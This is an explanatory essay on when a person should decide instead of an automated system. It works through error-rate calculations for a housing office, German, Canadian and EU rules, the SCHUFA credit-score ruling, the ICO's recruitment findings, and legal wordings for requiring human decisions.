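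| Refusing an applicant whose income is above the ceiling | Clear standard; no discretion; the office can reopen the file | AI decides with a human appeal |
| Asking an applicant for a missing page | Clear standard; a mistake costs a phone call | AI decides alone |

The office has told applicants that a person decides every case. By this reasoning, it promised too much and should say which refusals a person decides and which a person will reconsider on request. It could also let applicants opt out of the machine decision, a right discussed in *The right to human decision*, but it would then need enough officers to handle an unknown number of requests.

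Staff and caseload determine whether the office can keep its promise of human review. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 1,000 applications a week take 250 hours, or about seven full-time officers. An office with two officers would have less than five minutes for each file, and its reviewers would soon be rubber-stamping. The office can hire more people, let applicants wait longer or reserve fewer decisions. Discretionary refusals still require judgment, even when the office is short of officers.

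Some decisions come too fast for any number of staff to handle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that people are too slow to respond to events such as those in algorithmic trading. In such cases, people can only set limits in advance and decide whether to use the system at all. If a person ought to decide whether an action is taken, the organisation has to slow the process down or do without the action.

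### Whether review reduces errors

For decisions with an agreed standard, the office can calculate whether a reviewer would reduce the number of mistakes. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse. Review lowers total errors only if

AI error rate × catch rate > AI accuracy × false-alarm rate.

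The left side represents the mistakes that reviewers remove, and the right side the mistakes they add. The housing office's system gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, so its error rate is 5% and its accuracy 95%. If the reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 2%, they will wrongly reverse 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. They therefore reduce the total number of mistakes only if they correct more than 19 of the 50 wrong recommendations, which is a catch rate above 38%.

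| Catch rate | Mistakes removed | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| 38% | 19 | 19 | 50 |
| 60% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 80% | 40 | 19 | 29 |

The system is right 19 times for each time it is wrong, so to correct more errors than they introduce, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The required ratio rises as the system improves. Slightly more suspicious reviewers, who reverse 5% of correct recommendations, would wrongly reverse 47 or 48 cases a week and would need to catch more than 95% of the wrong recommendations.

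A single calculation for all 1,000 cases can hide a large difference between approvals and refusals. Suppose the system recommends 300 refusals, 30 of them wrong, and 700 approvals, 20 of them wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, reviewers of the refusals add an average of 5.4 mistakes a week, so they need to catch more than 18% of the wrong refusals to remove more mistakes than they add. Reviewers of the approvals add 13.6 mistakes and need to catch more than 68%. If reviewers catch 40% of wrong recommendations of both kinds, reviewing everything removes 20 mistakes and adds 19, which hardly seems worthwhile. The office would do better to review only the refusals, which removes 12 mistakes and adds about 5.

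Reviewing only appeals reduces the reviewers' work further. In the earlier example, 10 of the 30 wrongly refused applicants appealed, along with 40 whom the office had correctly refused. Reviewers with the same 40% catch rate would correct 4 mistakes by reading these 50 files, whereas they would correct 12 by reading all 300 refusals. Appeals yield more corrections per hour of work, but they leave 26 people wrongly refused, compared with 18 under full review. An office with few staff may reasonably choose appeals, provided it acknowledges how many people this leaves wrongly refused.

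### What the accuracy test leaves out

The test counts every mistake equally, although a wrongly refused family may spend the winter in a hostel. Suppose the office treats a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful approval. Reviewing refusals then reduces harm if reviewers catch more than 3.6% of the wrong ones. Reviewing approvals can't reduce harm, because the 13.6 correct approvals that reviewers reverse each week count as 68 units of harm, while catching every wrongful approval would prevent only 20.

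On these figures, it is better to send approvals automatically and have a person confirm each refusal. But that result depends on the factor of five. Because homes are scarce, a wrongful approval may take a home from someone further down the list, who will never know what happened. How to weigh that person against the refused family is a value choice, so accountable people should make it and publish the figure they choose.

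The total number of errors also doesn't show whom they affect. Review could lower the office's total from 50 to 39 but raise the number for applicants who write poor English, if reviewers mistrust those applicants' documents. The office should run the test separately for each group it has reason to worry about, though a small group may take months to produce enough cases.

The office also can't look up its catch rate. It has to try its reviewers on files whose right answers it already knows, and the result may not hold once the work becomes routine. The test also compares review only with the AI system acting alone. If officers working without AI would get 80 cases wrong, the office can't defend having them decide that way on grounds of accuracy, even when review fails the test.

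The formula can't be used where there is no agreed standard for what counts as a wrong decision. It also leaves out dignity, being heard and having someone to answer for the outcome. An office may reserve a decision for one of those reasons even though review adds mistakes, but it should then say so and state roughly how many extra mistakes it will accept. If accuracy was its only reason and review fails the test, it should drop the reviewer.

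### Discretion in Germany, impact in Canada

German administrative law reserves decisions that involve discretion for people. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding official decisions in individual cases, such as permits. According to Lexmea's text of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue such an act entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether a condition is met, as when an examiner marks an oral exam.

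*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published by Gesetze Bayern, gives the necessary permission for broadcasting fees. It allows regional public broadcasters to issue fee notices entirely by machine, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Under the same test, a German housing office could automate refusals based on an income ceiling if a law allowed it, but not discretionary refusals.

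The German test does not depend on how much is at stake. It reserves a decision about a small fee waiver for a person if the official has discretion, but not a severe decision that follows automatically from the facts. For instance, German traffic law requires the authority to withdraw a driver's licence at eight penalty points, so the test would not stop a legislature from handing that decision to a machine, even for someone who drives for a living. Some German lawyers argue that the test is too strict, and that automation should be unlawful only when an individual case may have special circumstances. That would allow many routine decisions to be automated, but the authority would need a way to recognise unusual cases before the machine decided them.

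Canada's federal government sorts decisions mainly by their consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels. The effects of a decision are often reversible and brief at Level I, and often irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. The 2023 text allows decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, "The final decision must be made by a human."

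The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At those levels, it added a requirement that people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. At Levels I and II, it gave people a part in quality assurance and the power to override the output. The consultancy Button says in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* that the amended directive requires direct human intervention only from Level III up.

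Departments score their own systems using a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk. A score of up to 25% gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

The scoring can leave a high-impact decision below Level III, the level at which a person must decide. The questions about impact on people, including reversibility, carry 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A decision with the highest possible impact score would therefore get only 31% from those questions, which is Level II, and would need points from elsewhere to reach Level III. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, so ignorance can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of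 the points for reducing risk may also deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II. Good safeguards could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, although they may have nothing to do with the reason for it.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to full automation and also to a score or summary that an officer sees before deciding, which Germany's section 35a does not address. The guide leaves out systems that only apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, and lists exclusions for some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. The table compares the two rules for a body that both would cover.

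| Type of decision | Germany's section 35a | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed legal rule, minor outcome | AI may decide if a law allows it | Outside the directive |
| Fixed legal rule, grave outcome | AI may decide if a law allows it | Outside the directive if applying the rule takes no judgment |
| Discretion, minor outcome | A person decides | AI may decide |
| Discretion, grave outcome | A person decides | A person decides, if the questionnaire gives Level III or IV |

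Neither the German nor the Canadian rule reliably reserves a grave decision that involves no discretion. An organisation that asks separately about discretion and reversibility would notice such a decision. The German rule is harder to manipulate, because a court can say whether a statute gives discretion, whereas a Canadian department can adjust its answers to a questionnaire. If departments answer honestly, Canada's rule keeps officials free for the decisions that matter most.

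### Courts that keep judging for judges

Several courts and legislatures reserve all judicial decisions for humans, whatever the stakes. China's Supreme People's Court, in its 2022 opinions on AI in the judicial field, allowed AI to assist judges but barred it from deciding cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only as a reference and remain responsible for the judgment. A recital in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly accepts AI as support for judges but says that final decision-making must remain a human activity. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties.

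Canada's Federal Court made a more limited promise in its 2023 principles on its own use of AI. It said it would not use AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

The six questions may not all favor the same answer. A claim for an unpaid invoice can have a clear standard and a reversible outcome, and courts receive many such claims, which favors letting a machine decide, with an appeal to a judge. But courts have a reason to resist this, because a judgment is often the last chance to correct earlier mistakes. If a machine at the housing office has already decided against someone, another machine should not decide the appeal. This reason is strongest for reviewing courts and criminal trials, and much weaker for an undisputed debt.

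A ban on AI judging is easy to state and gives the public something definite to rely on, but it can leave open how much a judge may rely on AI advice. Under the European recital, a judge could sign an AI-written draft and still count as having made the final decision. China's opinions allow such a draft only as a reference, and Canada's Federal Court would have to consult the public before using one in a judgment.

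### Force, nuclear weapons and pledges of human control

The most specific promise governments have made to keep a decision human concerns the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Without the word "informing", the commitment would allow a president to decide in person on the basis of a machine's warning that nobody had examined. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's published account of their meeting.

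Whether to use nuclear weapons is the easiest decision to settle with the six questions. Nobody can undo it, no standard of correctness could be tested on past examples, and such decisions are very rare. The only argument for letting a machine decide is the shortage of time, and that is a better reason to build forces that can survive an attack and respond later.

Conventional force involves far more decisions, often made at high speed, and the promises about them are looser. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might approve each target, in which case a person decides each strike, or might approve only an area and a type of target and leave the weapon to choose the individual targets.

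Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

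The written phrase therefore covers all AI but doesn't specify a decision, and the sentence about military decisions exists only as one official's description. Even if both governments had signed Bessent's version, "involved" could mean that a commander approved the strike or that an analyst checked the map the week before. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons at least identified the decision, though it was short and also had no means of verification.

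Britain is trying to get more governments to commit themselves. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), starts from the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems and lists four guardrails:

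- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact is still a proposal with no agreed text. Its main concern is AI that could improve itself without human direction. For that danger, the power to intervene may matter more than human approval of each decision, but it is uncertain whether people would have that power. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful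 systems.

None of the four guardrails reserves a decision for people. A government could follow all of them and still let an AI system refuse someone housing or choose a prison sentence, as long as a person was able to intervene. Negotiators who want to reserve decisions would have to name them, as the nuclear statements do. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will not soon have such a law in which to name them.

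## Finding the step at which the decision is made

A rule that reserves a decision often covers only the last step, such as signing the refusal letter. By then, earlier steps may have settled the outcome. Suppose the housing office keeps its promise by having an officer sign every letter. If software has already selected the evidence, scored the applicant and put the file in a queue marked "refuse", the officer could sign 300 refusals a week without deciding any of them. To check whether a person is making the decision, the office has to follow an application from the beginning and find the point after which nobody is likely to change the result.

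### From the pool to the signature

Some people drop out before they apply. The office's website might have an eligibility checker that tells people above the income ceiling not to continue. A woman who enters her income before tax, when the rule uses income after tax, sees that message and closes the page. She is not among the 1,000 applicants, so no reviewer will see her case and the office's refusal figures won't include it.

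For those who do apply, the form limits what a reviewer can know. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. The system took no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing, according to a judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). An adviser who talks to the job seeker can ask about these things. Reviewers who have only the score and the data behind it will often agree with the system because they see nothing on the screen that would make them disagree.

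A score reduces an applicant's file to a number. Two housing applicants may both score 48, one because of rent missed three years ago and the other because of a new job. Whoever set the weights decided how much each of these facts counts, and a reviewer who sees only "48" can't reconsider that decision.

A threshold turns the score into a result. If a manager raises the pass mark from 50 to 55 and 40 more applicants a week fall below it, the manager has changed their results without reading their files. This is a human decision about a group, which the office may be entitled to make, but it doesn't fulfil the office's promise that a person would decide each case.

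Ranking has a similar effect when there isn't enough for everyone who qualifies. Suppose 700 people qualify for 20 vacant homes, and an officer works down the system's list until the homes run out. Even if the officer turns down three people near the top and continues to number 23, the person at number 400 had no chance of getting a home.

The office may also send officers only the cases the system is uncertain about. This saves time, but a wrong refusal the system makes with high confidence then goes out unread. A letter that goes out by default after five days may also go out unread. If officers must sign every letter, but signing takes a second and reopening a case takes an hour, requiring a signature will rarely change the decision.

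### When a credit score is the decision

The leading case on this problem concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that sells information about whether people are likely to pay their debts. It calculates a person's score on the assumption that they will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

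OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it only prepared decisions that lenders made.

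The court rejected that view in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that the score met each of them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
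- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
- The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

The court asked whether the score was automated, so it didn't need to ask whether the lender's refusal was. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes a bank employee making the final decision, but the court's own account of the facts mentions no employee. On the court's reasoning, an employee who drew strongly on the score would not have changed the answer.

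The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender would have to explain a calculation it generally knows nothing about. OQ would have a right to an explanation she could not get, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. A large organisation could do much the same internally by having one department score people and another sign the decision letters.

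The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it took the strong reliance in this case from the Wiesbaden court's description. The Wiesbaden court had also observed that banks refused low scorers even when the loan otherwise seemed worthwhile, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. That is better evidence of reliance than a high refusal rate among low scorers, because a careful bank that examined the same unpaid debts might refuse the same people without using the score.

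The ruling means that Article 22 can apply to companies that only supply scores, as well as to their customers. If customers draw strongly on a score, the supplier may not produce it unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the supplier and the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The supplier must also be able to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

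A supplier's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores. A score could be a decision if a phone company refuses everyone below 50, but only information if a mortgage lender reads it alongside payslips and a house valuation. A supplier that doesn't know how its scores are used can't tell whether it is making decisions.

### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

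In one Austrian case the credit score's role was easy to establish. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The refusal involved two automated decisions by different companies, only one of them lawful. In September 2025 the authority held that KSV1870, the credit agency which supplied the score, had made an unlawful automated decision, because the agency had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no legal authorisation. The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little about it.

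Customers usually can't see how a lender reached its decision. Some German regional courts presumed that the score had been decisive, while PayTechLaw reports that higher regional courts, including those in Munich and Nuremberg, demanded specific proof. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the stricter approach on 21 October 2026. The claimant had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies about him. In the figures sent to one bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA had not explained the difference.

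*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that a claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut this. The court rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice. Timing is weak evidence, since the same presumption would apply if a bank refused someone because of a low income. But SCHUFA can ask its customers how they use its scores, which would be hard for a refused applicant to do.

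SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals in this and three parallel cases, which now go back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants, but the Federal Court of Justice disagreed. For example, if SCHUFA calculates a "base score" only to inform the person concerned and sends it to nobody else, as it says it does, then no decision depends on that score.

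Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set a similar limit in a judgment of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order retailer had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead automatically to a refusal to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, but it did not establish that the retailer had refused this man anything. The higher court overturned the lower court's decision because the possibility of an effect was not enough. Both the German and the Austrian rulings require an actual adverse decision, which the woman who closed the housing office's eligibility checker does not have.

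A case about AMAS, a system used by the Austrian employment service, tested the ruling outside credit. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). The court distinguished SCHUFA's case because the employment service's advisers had real authority to decide, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* explains. The advisers also had to talk to job seekers, so they could learn about the motivation and debts that AMAS left out and weigh them against its estimate.

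PPC Land adds that advisers had to document any disagreement with a job seeker about the assessment. How often advisers departed from the algorithm would be a better sign than these records of whether they used their authority. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service's victory had little practical value, because it had already had to delete the AMAS data and the project was over.

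### Rejected by a click

In the same process, a person can decide some cases while software decides the rest. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this in recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk to it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

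Most of these employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The report's section *Meaningful human involvement* describes the usual arrangement. A tool analyses written applications and skills tests and gives each candidate a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers look at the scores on a dashboard and select by hand who goes on to the next stage. The employers argued this selection was meaningful human involvement, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who had done badly.

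The ICO illustrates this with a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green and also gives the manager their answers. The manager's training requires a review of every score, but in practice the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to make each one. The manager had the authority to choose differently and could have read every answer, so checking the job description and the software would not reveal the problem.

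The ICO also held that designing and configuring the scoring model is not enough to count as meaningful involvement. The people who do this work finish long before any candidate applies, so they can't alter a particular outcome. By the same reasoning, the housing manager who raises the pass mark to 55 has not considered the 40 applicants who then fall below it.

The study can't show how common the practice is. The employers volunteered, the ICO says it did not conduct an audit or investigation, and its main finding is about what employers were "likely" doing. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, which would make the problem worse elsewhere, but they may also automate more than most. The ICO cites a survey from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

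The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are solely automated and apply the legal safeguards for those. Its draft guidance covers this choice in more detail.

### Reviewing acceptances and reviewing rejections

A person who reviews only the candidates a system has accepted can remove unsuitable ones but can't reinstate anyone it wrongly rejected. The reverse is true of a person who reviews only the rejections. An organisation that says "a person reviews the results" may be doing either.

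Employers have good reasons to concentrate on acceptances. There are fewer of them, and a bad hire costs the employer money, whereas a wrongful rejection mainly harms the candidate. Employers also see how the people they hire perform but rarely learn how those they reject would have done. A tool that rejects many good candidates can therefore keep an excellent reputation, as long as the candidates it passes are good.

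Candidates may accept this, judging by the choices job seekers made in Wang and colleagues' study. For the housing office, though, reviewing refusals came out better in the error calculations.

### Mapping a hiring process

To find where decisions are made, an organisation can list every step from entry to outcome, including steps run by other companies, such as job sites or score suppliers. For each step, it records who can change the outcome for an individual, what that person sees, what happens to cases that no one looks at, and how many people leave the process. This information should come from system logs and from watching people work, because the written procedure may differ from practice, as it did in the ICO's example, where the manager was supposed to review everyone.

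In a hypothetical example, a company with a policy that "a director makes every hiring decision" receives 1,200 applications for five warehouse supervisor vacancies.

| Step | Applicants who leave | Who can change an individual outcome | What they see | Cases no one looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job site chooses who sees the advert | Unknown | No one at the company | Total views | Never enter the pool |
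| The form asks about a forklift licence | 200 | No one | Nothing | Get an automatic rejection |
| A tool scores the answers | 0 | No one; the company sets only the general weights | Test results for the tool | Keep their score |
| The tool marks low scorers red, and a recruiter rejects them together | 600 | The recruiter | Names and red labels | Rejected with a single click |
| The tool ranks the rest, and the recruiter opens the top 80 | 320 | The recruiter | The ranked list | Rejected when the vacancy closes |
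| The recruiter reads 80 applications | 60 | The recruiter | Answers and CVs | None |
| Managers interview 20 people | 15 | The managers | The candidates themselves | None |
| The director signs five offers | 0 | The director | Names and salaries | The offer waits |

The policy reserves for a person the only step after scoring at which no applicant is rejected. The company turns down 1,195 people, and nobody reads the applications of 1,120 of them, or 94%. The recruiter and the interviewers consider the other 75. A recruiter, a panel of managers and a director all review the five people who get jobs, so if the company checked its process by examining successful applications, it would find human judgment in every one.

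The map also shows that the decision happens at different steps for different people. For a successful candidate it happens at the interview, and for a low scorer when the tool assigns a red label. The company can confirm this by picking a few people who left at each step and working out what would have kept them in. An applicant at number 300 on the list could have had a perfect CV and still been rejected, because the recruiter stopped at number 80. The recruiter's name appears in the log beside the 600 red rejections, but nothing in those applicants' answers could have affected whether the recruiter clicked to reject them.

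Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scored applicants are strong candidates, of whom 25 are among the 80 that the recruiter opens, 10 are further down the list and 15 have red labels. The recruiter can fill all 20 interview places with strong candidates and will probably conclude that the tool works well, even though nobody has read the applications of half the strong candidates. If the recruiter read 100 of the 920 unread applications at random, they would probably find two or three strong ones. The company would then know that it was losing good people, but the other 820 applicants would still not have had a human decision.

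The steps need different remedies. An applicant either has a forklift licence or doesn't, so the company can leave that rejection to software and let people correct a mistaken entry. "Fit" has no agreed standard, which was a reason to reserve that decision for a person, so the policy should require a recruiter to read an applicant's answers before rejecting them for lack of fit. At five minutes each, reading the 920 applications would take one recruiter about 77 hours, or two weeks. If the company won't spend that time, it should instead tell applicants that software rejects most of them and apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The director's signature can stay as a control on salary spending, though it has almost no bearing on who gets a job.

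## Writing the requirement into law

Once an organisation or legislature knows which decision a person should make, and at which step, someone has to write a rule that a court can apply. Legislators have used at least six wordings. The table compares what triggers each one, what the person must then do, who must prove what happened, and how an unwilling organisation might evade it.

| Legal form | Trigger | What the person must do | Who has to prove it | Likely way round it |
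|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on solely automated decisions (GDPR Article 22, UK Articles 22A to 22D) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part | In practice the organisation, which has the records | Add a reviewer who only signs |
| Duty to design for oversight (EU AI Act, Article 14) | A high-risk use on the Act's list | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | The developer, to regulators | Supply controls that nobody has time to use |
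| Rule that a person takes the decision (EU Platform Work Directive) | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | Take the decision | Depends on national law | Have someone confirm closures in bulk |
| Corroboration (California's SB 947) | An employer relies primarily on an automated output | Find other support for the output | Probably the worker or the labour authorities | Look up the data the system used |
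| Presumption of influence (Colorado's SB 26-189 and its rules) | The decision-maker sees a score or other output | Reconsider the decision if the person affected asks | The organisation, if it denies that the output mattered | Keep thorough records of a shallow review |
| Ban on AI in a role (Illinois's therapy law) | AI does the forbidden work | Do that work | The state regulator | Sell the product under another name |

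Only the platform rule and the Illinois ban reserve a decision outright for people. The other four impose duties on organisations that use AI, which can often meet those duties and still leave much of the deciding to software.

### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can therefore avoid the article by adding a person, and the article doesn't specify what that person has to do. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidelines that require oversight to be more than a token gesture. Under them, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

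Several drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud when its software flagged them. Uber argued that its risk team had examined the cases, and the district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. The drivers could hardly have proved this themselves, because everything between the alert and the account closure happened inside Uber.

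In a parallel case against another ride-hailing company, Ola, the district court found that software had decided, without anyone at Ola taking part, to deduct money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. That made the case simpler than Uber's. The Uber ruling is more useful to other claimants, but Uber lost partly because it produced so little evidence, and a company with a hurried review and better paperwork might have won.

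The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which puts into the statute what the European guidelines only recommend. The larger change is that the UK now allows most solely automated decisions, whereas the EU article forbids them unless an exception applies. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

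An English housing office could therefore let software refuse applicants whose income is above the ceiling, as long as it offered these safeguards. It would have much less freedom to let software rank applicants by medical need. An advantage of the British approach is that an office that can automate openly has less reason to employ someone to sign refusals they haven't read. Its weakness is that Article 22D lets a minister decide by regulation whether certain arrangements count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could declare a ten-second check sufficient.

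The ICO issued its guidance on automated decisions as a draft, so its recruitment findings are a better guide to how it applies the test. Its treatment of the red-labelled candidates suggests that an employer needs evidence of what its managers do with each group of applicants.

### A duty to design for oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

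The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about essential public benefits, and a recital mentions housing assistance. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

These are all abilities, which a reviewer can have without using. If the housing office bought a system with a clear explanation of every score and a large "override" button, the developer could satisfy Article 14 while two officers rushed through 1,000 files a week. The office would breach its own duty only if a regulator judged that its officers lacked the necessary competence, training, authority or support. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 generally requires no more than a switch. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match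 until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act lets governments waive this requirement for some police and border uses.

The main strength of a design duty is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to document how people can oversee the system before selling it. A regulator then doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. Developers can still avoid the duty by arguing that their tool only prepares a decision for a person, since the Act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks. That exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which include most systems that score applicants.

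### A person must take the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the plainest wording of the six. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, and requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account, or any other decision that harms them as much, "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22, this rule makes no exceptions for consent or contracts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

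The directive also requires that the people who decide have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. That ban addresses one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe, in which reviewers have a formal right to disagree but suffer for using it.

A platform must give a worker who loses an account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker may then ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Giving reasons makes it riskier to approve a closure without considering it, because the worker can compare the reasons with what happened. But reasons are weaker evidence of human judgment than they used to be, because software can now write a plausible explanation for a closure that nobody considered.

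The directive does not define what counts as a human being "taking" a decision. Suppose a platform employee closes 200 flagged accounts an hour. That allows 18 seconds for each, which the employee may spend entirely on checking that the name matches the alert. A court could apply the reasoning from the Uber case and hold that the employee's involvement was symbolic. It could also hold that an authorised person closed the account and that the directive requires no more. Until courts settle the point, a national legislature would do well to specify what the person must read and whom they must hear.

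### Corroboration and the duty to inquire

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, covers employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. When an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, the law requires a person to corroborate that output first.

"Primarily" covers more decisions than the "solely" in Article 22. An employer who has read a worker's file but gives the most weight to a productivity score relies primarily on the score, even if the employer signs the decision. But nobody can measure how much weight a manager gave the score. A manager who says that the score only confirmed an existing impression may be telling the truth, and a worker will struggle to show otherwise.

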